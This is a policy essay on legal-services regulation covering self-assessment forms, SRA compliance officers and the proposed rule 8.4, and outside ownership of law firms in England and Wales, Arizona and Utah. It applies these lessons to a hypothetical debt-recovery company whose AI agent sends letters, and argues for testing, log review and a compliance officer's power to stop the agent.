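### Using self-assessment for AI agents

The debt-recovery company could benefit from a similar form. Its directors may never have asked what happens when a customer pays by standing order, and a question from the regulator could make them find out. The questions would need to be based on real failures, as the ten areas were.

Firms would probably copy whatever examples the regulator gave. In Fortney and Gordon's survey, 92 per cent of firms regularly verified their lawyers' credentials, as the form suggested, but only 66 per cent regularly had a lawyer from outside a case review the current files, a practice the form did not suggest. A form for AI agents should therefore suggest the control that matters most, such as comparing every letter with the ledger before it goes out.

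The regulator should not rely on the company's rating of itself. Test results would be better evidence, and the company can produce them because an AI agent, unlike a law firm's lawyers, can redo old cases from scratch. The company could run the agent on 1,000 old accounts for which it already knows the right answer, including 50 where the customer had paid by standing order. If the agent threatened ten of those 50 customers, its measured error rate for that type of payment would be 20 per cent. The regulator could then repeat the test to check the figure.

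The learning that may have helped the law firms may not carry over to AI agents. If the debt-recovery company's directors discover that their agent misreads standing orders, the agent will keep misreading them until somebody changes its software or instructions. The form would need to record who made the change and whether the agent then passed the same test.

An assessment could also go out of date quickly. In Fortney and Gordon's survey, only 54 per cent of firms had completed more than one form. A single assessment may be tolerable in a law firm whose staff and habits change slowly, but if the developer replaces the debt agent's model, last month's results may no longer apply. The company should repeat its tests after every major change.

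Client complaints would be an especially poor measure of the debt agent's behaviour, because they could fall while the agent became more aggressive. The company's client is the joiner, who may be delighted with an agent that frightens people into paying. The customer who receives a false threat is not a client, so under the Uniform Law she could report serious misconduct but could not bring the lesser kind of complaint that might lead to modest compensation.

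The company may also be reluctant to write down what it finds, because people could use its records to sue it. Fortney and Gordon propose legal protection for such records. They cite an earlier survey of managing partners in Texas, 36 per cent of whom said they would be more likely to have colleagues review their firms' work if the results stayed out of court. Protection could encourage honest testing, but a blanket rule would make it harder for the debt agent's victims to prove what the company knew. A narrower rule might protect the directors' written assessment but not the test results or the agent's logs.

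Once a regulator had licensed enough companies like this one, it could avoid much of the uncertainty in the New South Wales research. It could choose half of them at random to assess themselves immediately and ask the others to do so a year later. Before the second group began, the regulator could test every company's agent on the same invented accounts instead of waiting for customers to complain. If the first group's agents made fewer mistakes, selection and regression to the mean would be unlikely explanations.

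## Do compliance officers catch problems inside firms?

A self-assessment form helps only if someone in the firm acts on the answers. In England and Wales, that is largely the job of the compliance officer for legal practice (COLP) and the compliance officer for finance and administration (COFA), whom law firms have had to appoint since 2012. There is little evidence on how well they do it, and the most detailed evidence comes from the regulator that approves them.

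### What the SRA found in 25 firms

In December 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published a thematic review, *Compliance officers*. SRA staff visited 25 firms, ranging from sole practices to firms with more than 50 solicitors, and interviewed 36 officers. They also looked at office manuals, training records and the firms' logs of rule breaches.

Most of the officers were senior. About 72 per cent had been legally qualified for over 15 years, all but one were managers and about 75 per cent were owners. They should have had the standing to challenge a colleague, but they had little time to do it. All of them had at least one other role in the firm. One, who was also the managing director, compared doing both jobs to driving a speedboat while "throwing anchors out the back". On average, the officers spent 26 per cent of their time on compliance, or about nine hours of a 35-hour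 week.

Nobody reported any competition for the posts, and only one officer had received a pay rise for accepting one. Another officer, who was about to retire, said the firm had been getting "compliance on the cheap" and would now have to pay a lot for a replacement.

The SRA seems to be mistaken in reporting that different people held the two posts in 63 per cent of the firms. Thirteen of the 36 interviewees held both posts. If they worked at 13 different firms, different people could have held the posts in at most 12 of the 25 firms, or 48 per cent. The 63 per cent is probably the share of interviewees who held only one post.

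The officers knew less about their duties than their experience would suggest. Most COFAs (78 per cent) could describe everything the role required, but only one COLP could. The question may partly have tested memory, since a COLP has five duties to remember and a COFA has three, and either can look them up. More worryingly, only half of the officers had read the SRA's guidance on what to report. Seventeen said they relied on their own professional experience to decide, and none of them had read the guidance. Only 44 per cent could show that they had done any training for the role in the past year.

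Most firms had checks in place. For example, 83 per cent reviewed files and 69 per cent brought in an outside auditor. But 41 per cent kept only partial records of their officers' decisions, leaving out the circumstances of a breach or the reasons for the response. A new officer reading those records might learn that there had been a problem with a client's money, but not what happened or why nobody told the SRA.

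### Nine referrals from 1,377 reports

Over three years, the officers received 1,377 internal reports from about 2,600 staff. They referred nine of these to the SRA, and 86 per cent of the officers had not reported anything to it.

The SRA was concerned by this low figure, but it is hard to interpret. Firms have to report serious breaches, and many internal reports may concern minor ones, such as an email sent to the wrong client. An officer who receives 150 reports of that kind and refers one may be doing the job properly. Alternatively, some officers may have kept quiet about serious breaches because reporting them would have hurt a firm they partly owned. To find out, the SRA would have needed to read the other 1,368 reports and judge how many it should have received. It reviewed the officers' procedures instead.

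Three of the 25 firms produced 82 per cent of the internal reports, while the other 22 averaged fewer than four a year each. Those three firms may be large, have more problems, or have staff who feel safer admitting mistakes. If a regulator treated a high number of reports as a bad sign, firms would have a reason to record fewer.

The SRA acknowledges that its sample was small and that the officers were talking to their own regulator during a compulsory visit. It tried to address this by testing the officers' knowledge as well as asking them about themselves. The percentages are still rough. Even if the SRA had picked the 36 officers at random, a finding of 50 per cent would be compatible with a figure between about 34 and 66 per cent across the profession.

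The bigger problem is that every firm must have both officers, so the SRA had no firms without them for comparison. More interviews would not solve this. The SRA also did not measure whether firms with better officers had less misconduct. The research in New South Wales had weaknesses, but it did count complaints before and after self-assessment. The SRA's review gives good reason to think that many officers lack time and training, but it does not show how much worse their firms would be without them.

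### The officer who must report himself

Suppose the owner of a small conveyancing firm takes £40,000 from the client account to pay his staff. The firm's compliance officer for finance and administration must ensure that the Solicitors Regulation Authority is told promptly. If the owner also holds that role, he has to report himself, and he controls the records that might reveal what he did to anyone else.

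The SRA used this argument in its *Further consultation on client money in legal services* (2025). Its main example was Axiom Ince, a law firm that grew quickly by buying others before the SRA closed it in October 2023. The firm's sole owner was also its managing director and held all its compliance roles. An independent review for the LSB said this arrangement presented "significant risk". New Law Journal reports that the LSB then directed the SRA to deal with the harm that can arise when one person holds several roles.

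The same thing happens in less prominent cases. The SRA fined a woman who had been an owner, manager, COLP and COFA of her firm. An SRA investigator had found that the firm failed to keep accurate client ledgers and had a shortage in its client account.

These cases show how the safeguard can fail, but not how often. If three-quarters of compliance officers own part of their firm, most firms that collapse will have had an owner in the post even if ownership makes no difference to the risk. The SRA would need to compare the collapse rate of firms where one person controls everything with that of similar firms where nobody does.

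The penalties for neglecting the role may not deter a dishonest owner. In August 2026 a senior solicitor received a reprimand and a one-year ban from being a COFA for multiple rule breaches (Rose, 2026, *Solicitor banned from COFA role over multiple rule breaches*). In a February 2026 case, the tribunal fined a partner who held both compliance posts £500 and his firm £2,500 (Law Gazette, *Decisions filed recently with the Law Society*). Sanctions like these might make a careless officer more careful, but someone who has stolen client money already risks losing his career, and reporting himself increases that risk.

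### How rule 8.4 would work

The SRA has responded with a set of new authorisation rules, usually called rule 8.4 after the first of them. Its board made the rules in April 2026 and the LSB approved them in August. The SRA planned to phase them in from January 2027, but announced a pause on 30 September because small firms objected strongly (Rose, *SRA announces "pause" to compliance officer rule changes*, 2026). On 22 October it confirmed that none of the rules would start in January (Rose, *SRA pushes "proactive supervision" as it mulls compliance role reform*, 2026). It has not set a new date and may change the rules first.

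The approved rules apply to a firm if its turnover in its last accounting year was more than £600,000, or if it held more than £2 million of client money at any point in that year. The firm must check whether its COLP or COFA is a manager or owner who can "unilaterally determine or direct significant management decisions" about its structure or running. If so, that person must give up either the post or the power. The rules treat sole owner-managers separately because they make such decisions alone.

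| Who holds the compliance post? | Turnover above £600,000 | Lower turnover, but client money above £2 million | Below both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or owner who can decide alone, in a firm with several managers or owners | Can hold neither post | Can hold neither post | No new limit |
| A sole owner-manager | Can hold neither post | Can be COLP but not COFA | No new limit |

A firm with a turnover of £600,000 or less can also claim an exemption if it exceeds the £2 million limit because of unusual transactions. For example, a small probate practice might handle the sale of one very expensive house. It can keep its existing officers if it stayed under the limit in both previous years, promptly tells the SRA that it is using the exemption, and records its reasons.

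The board's April version did not include the word "unilaterally". Firms took that version to mean that no senior manager could be a compliance officer, so the SRA added the word. Armstrong, the SRA's director of strategy and policy, explains in a post on its website, *Strengthening effective oversight*, that a firm whose managers already share decisions may not have to change anything. Other firms could start making major decisions jointly, give the compliance role to somebody else or stop holding client money.

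With a turnover of £2 million, the debt-recovery company would be in scope. If its solicitor and engineer must agree on every major decision, either could still hold a compliance post they were otherwise eligible for. If the engineer can decide alone what the agent may offer thousands of debtors, he probably could not be the COFA.

The rule's boundary is unclear, partly because the SRA's board preferred a general principle to a precise definition. Stephen Nelson, a former head of legal at the SRA, asked whether a manager who can veto a decision is "directing" it, according to Legal Futures' *SRA "adding to confusion" around COLP/COFA changes*. He also pointed out that all of a firm's managers already share legal responsibility for its compliance. If sharing responsibility is enough to exempt someone, the rule may apply to hardly anyone in a firm with two or more managers.

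### Would separating the roles work?

The Law Society doubts that compliance officers catch problems inside firms. According to the SRA's *Client money in legal services* (2026), the society argued in its consultation response that a controlling owner could appoint an officer he can influence. The Devon and Somerset Law Society asked whether a subordinate could restrain a boss who meant to do wrong.

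The compliance officer probably couldn't restrain the owner, but she might not need to. If she can see the bank statements and call the SRA, the owner has to deceive her or persuade her to join in, and either is harder than acting with no one checking. She also has more legal protection than she used to. In June 2026, Legal Futures' *SRA presses on with separating management and compliance roles* reported that the SRA had become a "prescribed person" under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects staff who report to the SRA in the reasonable belief that doing so is in the public interest.

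Jade Gani, who runs a small firm and helped found an alliance to oppose the changes, objected for a different reason. She told the Law Gazette that owners often know most about their firm's finances, so an outsider might provide worse oversight. This is a good argument when the danger is an honest mistake, but the person who knows the accounts best is also best able to hide theft.

Small firms also objected to the thresholds. The SRA took the £600,000 figure from its approval process, which is lighter for firms below that threshold. Rose's *Law Society urges "targeted risk" model for COLP/COFA reform* (2026) reports that the Law Society called the likely results "arbitrary" because two firms with the same risks could fall on opposite sides of it. In Legal Futures' *Regulate sole practices on evidence, not turnover* (2026), a sole practitioner described the figure as "a ceiling on growth".

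The SRA replied that firms above this threshold hold 94.5 per cent of all client money, and that medium and larger firms account for about 84 per cent of the value of compensation fund claims. It kept the turnover threshold but raised the client money threshold from £500,000 to £2 million. This cut the number of firms in scope with a turnover below £600,000 from 1,302 to 576, while the share of client money covered fell only from 99.9 to 99 per cent. The number of sole owner-managers affected fell from about 730 to about 430.

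That was a sensible concession, since it spared more than half of the small firms and gave up very little coverage. But the coverage figures measure only how much money would be in firms subject to the rule. The SRA has not shown how often a separate officer would prevent or expose a theft, and how much safer the money would be depends on that. In the 2025 consultation, it admitted that it lacked conclusive evidence about which safeguards would work best. According to Rose, the LSB's decision also recorded that the SRA had relied on "limited information".

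The costs are easier to estimate. The Sole Practitioners Group expected an outside COFA to cost each sole owner-manager £5,000 to £12,000 a year, or more. For 430 firms, that is £2.2 million to £5.2 million a year. To be worth the money, the rule would need to prevent losses of about that size at those firms. The group also predicted that many of these firms would close or stop holding client money, leaving some clients without an affordable lawyer. The SRA accepted that sole owner-managers would be affected most, and that disabled and Asian solicitors were overrepresented among those affected.

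Gani's alliance estimates that about 1,660 firms are most affected. Rose reports in *Row over vote of no confidence in SRA to rumble on* (2026) that the alliance's supporters pressed for a vote of no confidence in the SRA's board at the Law Society's annual meeting in October.

A less burdensome alternative, which the SRA considered, is to require a second senior person to approve certain decisions. The conveyancer could then keep both posts but would need approval for an unusual withdrawal from the client account. The SRA rejected the idea because it thought a second signature would not provide enough assurance by itself and would add to firms' burdens if they also had to separate the posts. It still seems worth trying for the smallest firms, because it puts a check directly on withdrawals.

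The Law Society would prefer the SRA to identify risky firms from data it already collects, such as late filings, client money records and disciplinary history. This would spare well-run firms, but it would work only if the SRA noticed the warning signs and acted on them. An officer inside the firm might see trouble before it appeared in any filing.

The SRA now says it will test alternatives with the profession. In the meantime, it will ask firms it considers higher-risk to show that their compliance officers can work independently. The City of London Law Society suggested repeating the thematic review after any change to see whether the officers had improved. Checking a sample of the breaches that officers chose not to report, before and after the change, would be even more useful.

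### What an officer for AI agents would need

The COLP's duties already cover the work of the debt-recovery company's agent, but compliance officers learn much of what they know from staff who report problems. An agent that misreads a standing order will not usually report the mistake, because it has no sign that it made one.

The COLP therefore needs to be able to read the agent's logs herself. If she relies on a monthly summary from the engineer, she will see only what he thinks is important. In the logs, she could search for every demand sent within a week of a payment. She should record how many customers a fault affected and why she did or did not tell the SRA. The number matters because a false demand that may be a minor slip when sent to one person could well be a serious breach when sent to 300.

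The compliance officer also needs the power to stop the agent without asking anyone. If a fault appears on Friday evening and nobody can act until Monday, an agent that sends 2,000 letters a day will send about 4,000 more over the weekend. Somebody must hold the same power when she is away, yet 44 per cent of the firms in the SRA's review had no deputy compliance officer. It would help if she could stop only the threats of court action and leave ordinary reminders running, because she would hesitate less if she didn't have to shut down the whole business. The directors should need her agreement to restart the agent, or have to tell the SRA if they overrule her.

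Nelson's question about vetoes matters here because stopping the agent could halt most of the company's work. If a director who served as COLP had that power, someone might argue that she was unilaterally directing a significant management decision. If so, rule 8.4 would disqualify her for having the power she needed. The SRA could avoid this by stating that a power to stop a system for safety reasons does not count as directing such a decision. The rule does not apply to an employed COLP who is neither a manager nor an owner.

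A compliance officer does not need to be able to build an AI agent, but she must be able to tell whether somebody has tested it properly. The role of compliance officer for finance and administration (COFA) in law firms suggests that regulators should make sure officers have this kind of competence. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) asked about financial knowledge, 63 per cent of the people it questioned had done their own research and 22 per cent had an academic qualification in finance, but 19 per cent had none of the relevant training or experience it asked about.

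A lawyer and a technical specialist could share the job. In the SRA's review, 91 per cent of the officers who held only one of the two posts spoke to their counterpart every day. The specialist should not be the engineer who chose the agent's settings, because they would be checking their own work.

The COLP's independence also depends on her pay and her time. If her bonus rises with the amount of debt the agent collects, she loses money whenever she stops the agent. Nine hours a week, the average in the SRA's review, would not be enough if she also had to supervise the agent's cases, because reviewing 40 difficult letters a day at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours a day.

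Finally, she needs protection from dismissal. The SRA's rules and the 1998 Act protect her if she makes a report, but switching off the agent is not itself a report. The directors could say they dismissed her for costing the company a week's revenue. Whenever a compliance officer leaves, the SRA could require the company to explain why in writing, and could ask the officer for her own account. It could do this when the company seeks approval for a replacement, which is already required. If she had stopped the agent shortly before losing her job, the SRA should also ask for the logs.

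## What happened when non-lawyers were allowed to own law firms?

Directors who sack a compliance officer for stopping the agent may be acting for their shareholders' benefit. An outside investor owns 30 per cent of the debt-recovery company, and most companies that sell AI services also have outside investors. The closest evidence on whether a licence can restrain such investors comes from alternative business structures (ABSs), which are law firms that can have outside owners. England and Wales has licensed these firms since 2012 and Arizona since 2021. Neither place's official figures show the widespread harm that opponents predicted, but the figures depend heavily on clients noticing that something went wrong.

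ABSs also differ so much that it is hard to generalise about them. For *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues interviewed 37 providers in England and Wales, Arizona and Utah that had used the new rules. Blue Bee Bankruptcy, a one-lawyer practice in Utah, wanted to give its long-serving paralegal a 10 per cent share. Another Utah lawyer wanted to retire and sell his firm to the son-in-law who had managed it for years. In England, the private equity firm Livingbridge paid more than $10 million for Stowe Family Law, which then doubled its number of offices. An average complaint rate for all these firms would be weak evidence of what happens when an investor wants a quick return.

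### England and Wales

The SRA had licensed 218 ABSs by January 2014, according to New Law Journal's *ABS 2 years old* (2014). They included an arm of the Co-operative, a retail group, and two firms involving the insurer Admiral. Solicitors Journal's *Private equity reshapes UK law firm governance* reports that the number of ABSs rose from 791 in 2017/18 to 1,257 in 2023/24, while the total number of firms fell from 10,407 to 9,147. ABSs therefore grew from under 8 per cent of firms to almost 14 per cent.

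Engstrom and colleagues reviewed earlier research on these firms and report that data from the SRA and the Legal Ombudsman, which handles clients' complaints, suggest little or no difference between ABSs and conventional firms. They also cite a survey in which 84 per cent of consumers were satisfied with their legal services, but that figure covers the whole regulated sector, so it doesn't show whether ABS clients were as satisfied as other clients.

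The similar complaint record is mildly reassuring, but most ABSs were existing law firms that had changed their ownership, often with the same lawyers doing the same work, so there was little reason to expect an immediate difference. Complaint rates are also hard to compare between firms that do different work, and ABSs do a lot of probate, wills and conveyancing. A client whose house purchase is late will complain within days, but a mistake in a will may not come to light until the client has died.

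Comparing sanctions is even harder because the SRA can impose much larger fines on an ABS than on a traditional firm without going to the tribunal. Even if both kinds of firm behaved the same way, ABSs would look worse in a count of the SRA's own large fines and better in a count of tribunal cases.

Lawyer ownership doesn't guarantee safety either. The sole owner of Axiom Ince was a solicitor.

### Slater and Gordon

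The most spectacular failure of an investor-owned law firm was that of Slater and Gordon, a personal injury firm from Melbourne, Australia. In May 2007 it became the first law firm in the world to list its shares on a stock exchange. It used the money it raised from investors to buy other firms, including Russell Jones & Walker in England. In 2015 it paid about £637 million for the professional services division of Quindell, an English company that handled many road accident claims.

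The purchase went badly almost at once. Slater and Gordon reported a loss of just over A$1 billion for the year to June 2016, mostly because the businesses it had bought were worth far less than it had paid. At the end of 2017 its lenders took about 95 per cent of the shares in exchange for cancelling debt.

These losses fell on shareholders and lenders. They are not evidence that clients received worse advice, but they illustrate how outside money could put clients at risk. A personal injury firm often gets paid only when a case ends, so a firm that has borrowed heavily has a reason to settle cases early for less than they are worth, and few clients would be able to tell.

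The debt-recovery company could face the same temptation. Suppose it keeps 10 per cent of whatever it collects, and a customer who owes the joiner £10,000 offers £6,000 today. The company would earn £600 now, or £1,000 if it held out for six months and won. A company that urgently needed cash might tell its agent to accept. The SRA's check on the investor's character might not prevent this, because it could happen even with an honest investor.

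The fall in complaints in New South Wales doesn't establish how non-lawyer ownership affects large companies like Slater and Gordon, because the incorporated practices there were mostly sole practitioners and small firms.

### Arizona's licences

Most American states allow only lawyers to own law firms, following the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which bans lawyers from sharing fees or ownership with non-lawyers. In August 2020 the Arizona Supreme Court abolished its version of the rule. According to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), the court had decided that the ban was an economic restriction, not an ethical rule. A committee now examines each application for an alternative business structure (ABS) licence and advises the court, which decides.

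The number of licensed firms grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 by the end of April 2025. The *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) records that the Arizona Supreme Court granted 51 licences in 2024 and refused none. Of the new licensees, 47 mainly provided legal services. But the committee does sometimes object, and in September 2025 it recommended refusing a licence to Scout Law Group, according to the court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-19* (2026).

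Every ABS must have a compliance lawyer, a member of the State Bar of Arizona who makes sure that the firm follows the rules. The role is similar to that of the compliance officer for legal practice in England and Wales. When the accounting group KPMG applied for a licence for its American law firm, the committee recommended also requiring the compliance lawyer to audit the firm's policies and procedures twice a year and keep a written report (Arizona Supreme Court, *Administrative Order No. 2025-43*, 2025). The report would be useful evidence only if somebody from outside the firm asked to read it.

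The State Bar investigates complaints and prosecutes the cases. In 2024 it took disciplinary action against two ABSs and two compliance lawyers. One firm received a reprimand and probation over its fee agreements and advertising. The other received probation and had to join a programme to improve its management, for failing to handle clients' cases diligently, keep clients informed or supervise its staff adequately. Both compliance lawyers received reprimands, one for failing in a managing lawyer's duties and in responsibilities towards non-lawyers. Arizona's regulators, like the SRA, can therefore take action against both a firm and the named person inside it.

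Two firms out of 114 is a small number, but the programme had only three dedicated staff, with some part-time and outside help, and a backlog of 79 applications.

### What the newspaper found

In early 2026 Laura Gersony, a reporter at the Arizona Republic, published an investigation that made the programme look much worse. According to LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026), she found that clients, prosecutors and others had accused more than a dozen licensed firms of harming clients or breaking consumer protection law. A woman in Texas accused one firm of bombarding her with automated calls and texts, and later settled. A federal judge in California accused another of misleading authors into giving up their place in a class-action settlement so it could make a "quick buck". Alabama prosecutors were investigating a third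 firm's connection with what they called a deceptive scheme involving car accident victims.

At least half of the licensed firms did business in other states, and only a tenth emphasised Arizona in their marketing. Some worked more like call centres, signing up clients across the country and passing their cases to other lawyers. Several members of the committee that advised on licences also earned money by advising applicants.

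Gersony's findings seem to contradict *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025), which was published a few months earlier and concluded that harm to consumers remained minimal. That Stanford study, a follow-up to the 2022 study of the same title, used firms' application papers and information that regulators had published, which in Arizona meant disciplinary orders. Gersony instead interviewed clients and read court records. A client in Alabama may not know that her firm is licensed in Arizona or that she can complain to the State Bar there. If she sues instead, her case won't appear in the disciplinary figures.

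Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that she had seen no data on whether ABSs harm clients more often than other firms do. Her objection is fair, because the newspaper set out to find problems and might also have found some at lawyer-owned firms that advertise nationwide for accident victims. A better comparison would count lawsuits and complaints against firms of that kind, with and without outside investors, in every state where they had clients.

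Such a comparison matters because Arizona's ABSs increasingly specialise in personal injury and mass claims, and private equity firms and litigation funders own a growing number of them. If these firms cause more trouble, the reason could be their owners, the kind of work they do, or both.

The Chief Justice, Ann Timmer, defended the programme but was uncomfortable with how some firms had used their licences. She rejected the suggestion that the court should do more to police misconduct. "We don't have the capacity to do that," she told the newspaper. This is worrying, because her court grants the licences. The rules already allow civil penalties of up to $1 million, so Arizona seems to lack investigators more than legal powers.

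In *Administrative Order No. 2026-31* (March 2026), the Arizona Supreme Court tightened the rules on who can get a licence. A licence must now benefit people located in Arizona "at least in part", and a firm's lawyers must provide at least some legal services themselves. The first condition looks easy to satisfy, since a firm with 50 clients in Arizona and 5,000 elsewhere could argue that it complied.

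### How Utah counts harm

Utah allowed more experiments than Arizona but watched them more closely. In August 2020 its Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which approved organisations can try things that the rules normally forbid. An organisation could ask for permission to have non-lawyer owners, to let non-lawyers or software give legal advice, or both. A new Office of Legal Services Innovation supervised the approved organisations.

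The office looked for specific harms instead of asking whether a lawyer had broken a rule. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three: the client got a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failed to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or bought a legal service that was unnecessary or unsuitable. Organisations had to tell clients that they were operating in the sandbox and explain how to complain. They also reported how many services they had provided, so the office could calculate a complaint rate.

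By the end of June 2022, Utah's sandbox had received 11 complaints, or one for every 2,123 services, and six of them concerned possible harm. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that the totals had reached 14 complaints, nine of them about harm, and 76,216 services by January 2024. It repeats an official figure of one complaint per 4,011 services and puts the share of services that led to complaints below 0.01 per cent. Neither figure matches the totals, which give a rate that is still very low, at one complaint per 5,444 services, or about 0.02 per cent.

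The first 23,000 or so services produced 11 complaints, and the next 53,000 produced only three, compared with about 25 at the earlier rate. Services may have improved, but the mix of work also changed. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category for most of the first 18 months of data, and business, immigration and military work later overtook them. Clients may also have become less likely to complain, or the office less likely to hear about their complaints. It is impossible to tell from complaint numbers alone which of these explains the drop.

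By April 2025 the total had reached 20 complaints, and LawNext reports that the Stanford researchers put the rate of harm at about one in 5,869 services.

In 2022, Engstrom and colleagues estimated a complaint rate for ordinary lawyers to compare with Utah's. An American Bar Association survey suggested about one complaint a year for every 15 lawyers. Using figures from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, they estimated that a lawyer provides about 215 services a year. From this they calculated one complaint per 2,150 services, almost the same as Utah's rate at the time.

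This calculation seems to be wrong, because 15 lawyers providing 215 services each would provide 3,225 services, not 2,150. On the corrected figure, the sandbox's complaint rate in 2022 was about 50 per cent higher than the rate for lawyers. By January 2024 its overall rate was lower than theirs. The comparison is too rough to show whether the sandbox did better or worse than lawyers, since legal aid lawyers may handle many more short cases than other lawyers do, and filling in a form is not comparable to fighting for custody of a child. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software provided around four-fifths of the sandbox's services, so its record only partly reflects new kinds of provider.

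The people who evaluated Utah's scheme had ties to it. Lucy Ricca, who worked on both Stanford studies, was the first executive director of the office that ran the sandbox and sat on its executive committee in 2022. Cornett and colleagues work with IAALS, a research institute that had published the model on which Utah largely based its scheme. The evaluators disclose these connections and the weaknesses in their data, but it would be better if someone who had no part in designing the scheme checked the results.

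### Why few complaints can mean little

The most important criticism of the Stanford evidence comes from one of the researchers, David Freeman Engstrom. On the Talk Justice podcast episode *New Data on Arizona and Utah's Innovations After 5 Years* (2025), he said that a lack of complaints about harm is different from a lack of harm. He expected legal software to cause small errors on a large scale. For instance, a program might push slightly too many people into bankruptcy when they should have fought a debt claim, and those people would probably never know.

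A hypothetical example shows how large the gap between complaints and harm could be. Suppose a program advises 10,000 people and gives harmful advice to 200 of them, or 2 per cent. If one in 50 of those 200 realises it and complains, the regulator receives four complaints, or one per 2,500 services, which is close to the rate that Utah reported in 2022.

A regulator could find such errors by having lawyers review a random sample of the advice. Utah planned audits for its riskier services, but Cornett and colleagues found that the office had completed only three. The auditors found no material or substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. These results are encouraging, but three audits are too few to show that dozens of organisations gave sound advice. Engstrom said that the office never had the resources for full oversight or for the data collection it had planned.

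The figures on harm make it unlikely that outside ownership quickly led to obvious disasters for large numbers of clients in Utah or in England and Wales. They do not rule out a steady level of bad advice, and Arizona's figures seem not to include serious allegations against particular firms.

### Why Utah narrowed the programme

Utah cut back its programme despite the low complaint rate. It had authorised 51 organisations by January 2024, but only 11 remained in the sandbox by the end of April 2025. The state's Supreme Court had announced in March 2023 that the sandbox would focus on organisations that would serve people who could not otherwise get legal help. Regulators temporarily stopped accepting applications, and in September 2024 the court asked for recommendations on what to do with organisations that did not meet the new criteria.

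Stanford Law School reports that regulators were concerned, among other things, about the concentration of outside-owned firms in personal injury and mass claims. Funding was another problem. Cornett and colleagues describe a scheme that relied on volunteers and spent too much of its effort on organisations that posed little risk. Some members of the legal profession also resisted the scheme.

The pilot will end in 2027 unless the court extends it. Some organisations told Cornett and colleagues that they hesitated to join because they did not know whether they could ever get a permanent licence. This uncertainty gives a regulator a lot of control, since an investor who behaves badly could soon lose the right to operate. But it also discourages careful investors who would need ten years to earn back their money.

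### Did more people get legal help?

Supporters of outside ownership usually defend it as a way to help people who can't afford a lawyer. In about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts, at least one side has no lawyer. In *The Big Four Accounting Law Firms*, the law professors Edward Adams and John Matheson argue that ABSs and looser rules on who can practise law could shrink or even close this gap in representation, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026).

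The results so far are much more modest. Of the 57 organisations in Arizona and Utah that Engstrom and colleagues studied in 2022, 84 per cent said they served consumers or small businesses. Law on Call, in Utah, offered small businesses access to lawyers for a $9 subscription. But the only organisations that mainly served people on low incomes were non-profits in Utah, which used trained non-lawyers to help with problems such as medical debt. Allowing investors to own law firms would not have been enough for these non-profits, because they needed permission for non-lawyers to give legal advice.

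Investors in Arizona have favoured personal injury work, where people without money can often find a lawyer already, because the lawyer takes a share of any compensation and the client pays nothing in advance. The investors' money has therefore not gone mainly to the people who struggle most to find a lawyer, such as tenants facing eviction, who have no prospect of compensation to share.

The government cut legal aid spending in England and Wales by 46 per cent between 2010–11 and 2015–16, just as the first ABSs were opening. Any measure of how ABSs affected access to legal help has to account for these cuts. In a 2020 survey of 17,500 adults who had faced a legal problem in the previous four years, a third had received no help. ABSs had not solved the problem, but the figure might have been higher without them.

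Utah's count of 76,216 services doesn't answer the question either. Some of the clients would otherwise have gone without help and others would have gone to a different firm, but the office didn't count how many were in each group.

### Did services become cheaper or better?

There is better evidence that outside ownership encourages new ways of working. Regulators and researchers in England and Wales have generally found ABSs more innovative than traditional firms, especially in their use of technology. In 2020 the Legal Services Board reported that ABSs were more likely to offer fixed fees and low-cost services. In Arizona and Utah, 49 per cent of the organisations in the 2022 study planned subscriptions or flat fees, and 61 per cent described some new technology.

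The American figures come mostly from licence applications, in which firms have an incentive to make their plans sound innovative, and some of the products did not exist yet. In England and Wales, the firms that became ABSs may already have been more inventive than others, and may have changed their ownership to raise money for a new idea. If so, the licence helped them carry out their plans but did not make them innovative.

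Ownership rules restricted how Hello Divorce, which combines online forms with help from lawyers, could operate in California. A customer who needed a lawyer had to go to a separate law firm, and the company could not charge one flat fee for the software and the lawyer together. In Utah, it could provide the whole service within one company. A customer who wants to know the full cost of a divorce would probably prefer that.

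Cheaper ways of working do not always lead to lower prices. Only a third of providers in a 2018 English survey said technology had reduced their costs. A 2020 study found the reforms had made only a limited difference to competition. A firm that cuts its costs can keep the savings if clients don't compare prices, and many people find the legal market too confusing to shop around.

Very few of the new services relied on software alone. Utah authorised only one organisation in its highest category of innovation, and it withdrew without opening. Engstrom suggested that the two states may be too small to repay the cost of building the software, that AI may not have been good enough, and that people who need help only once are not very profitable customers. Knowlton added that Utah's checks before launch may have put developers off. AI has improved much since then, and regulators in England have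 now licensed firms built around it, so the early lack of software may be weak evidence of what investors will fund next.

### The campaign to keep investors out

The American Bar Association's model rule reflects a fear that investors will put profits before clients and pressure lawyers to do the same. Several states have recently acted on this fear. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 prohibits lawyers from sharing fees with firms that non-lawyers own, according to The Washington Times (2026). This makes it harder for such a firm in Arizona to find clients in California and pass their cases to lawyers there. Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry* reports that Illinois has also banned fee-sharing with out-of-state alternative business structures (ABSs). On 2 October 2026, Tennessee's Supreme Court kept its ban on non-lawyer ownership but left open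 the possibility of reconsidering it (Akers, in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms*).

California and Illinois have a reasonable complaint about Arizona. A firm licensed there can affect people in states that had no say in granting the licence, and Arizona has admitted that it can't watch every firm. Another state can protect its residents quickly by banning fee-sharing, but the ban also catches harmless firms, such as one whose only non-lawyer owner is a paralegal with a 10 per cent share.

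A ban may not keep investors out. The Illinois law also tries to restrict managed services organisations, companies that supply a law firm's offices, staff, marketing and software for a fee. The lawyers still formally own the firm, but an investor can own the services company. If the firm can't operate without that company, the investor may have great influence over it. An ABS licence at least lets the regulator find out who the investor is and attach conditions to the shareholding.

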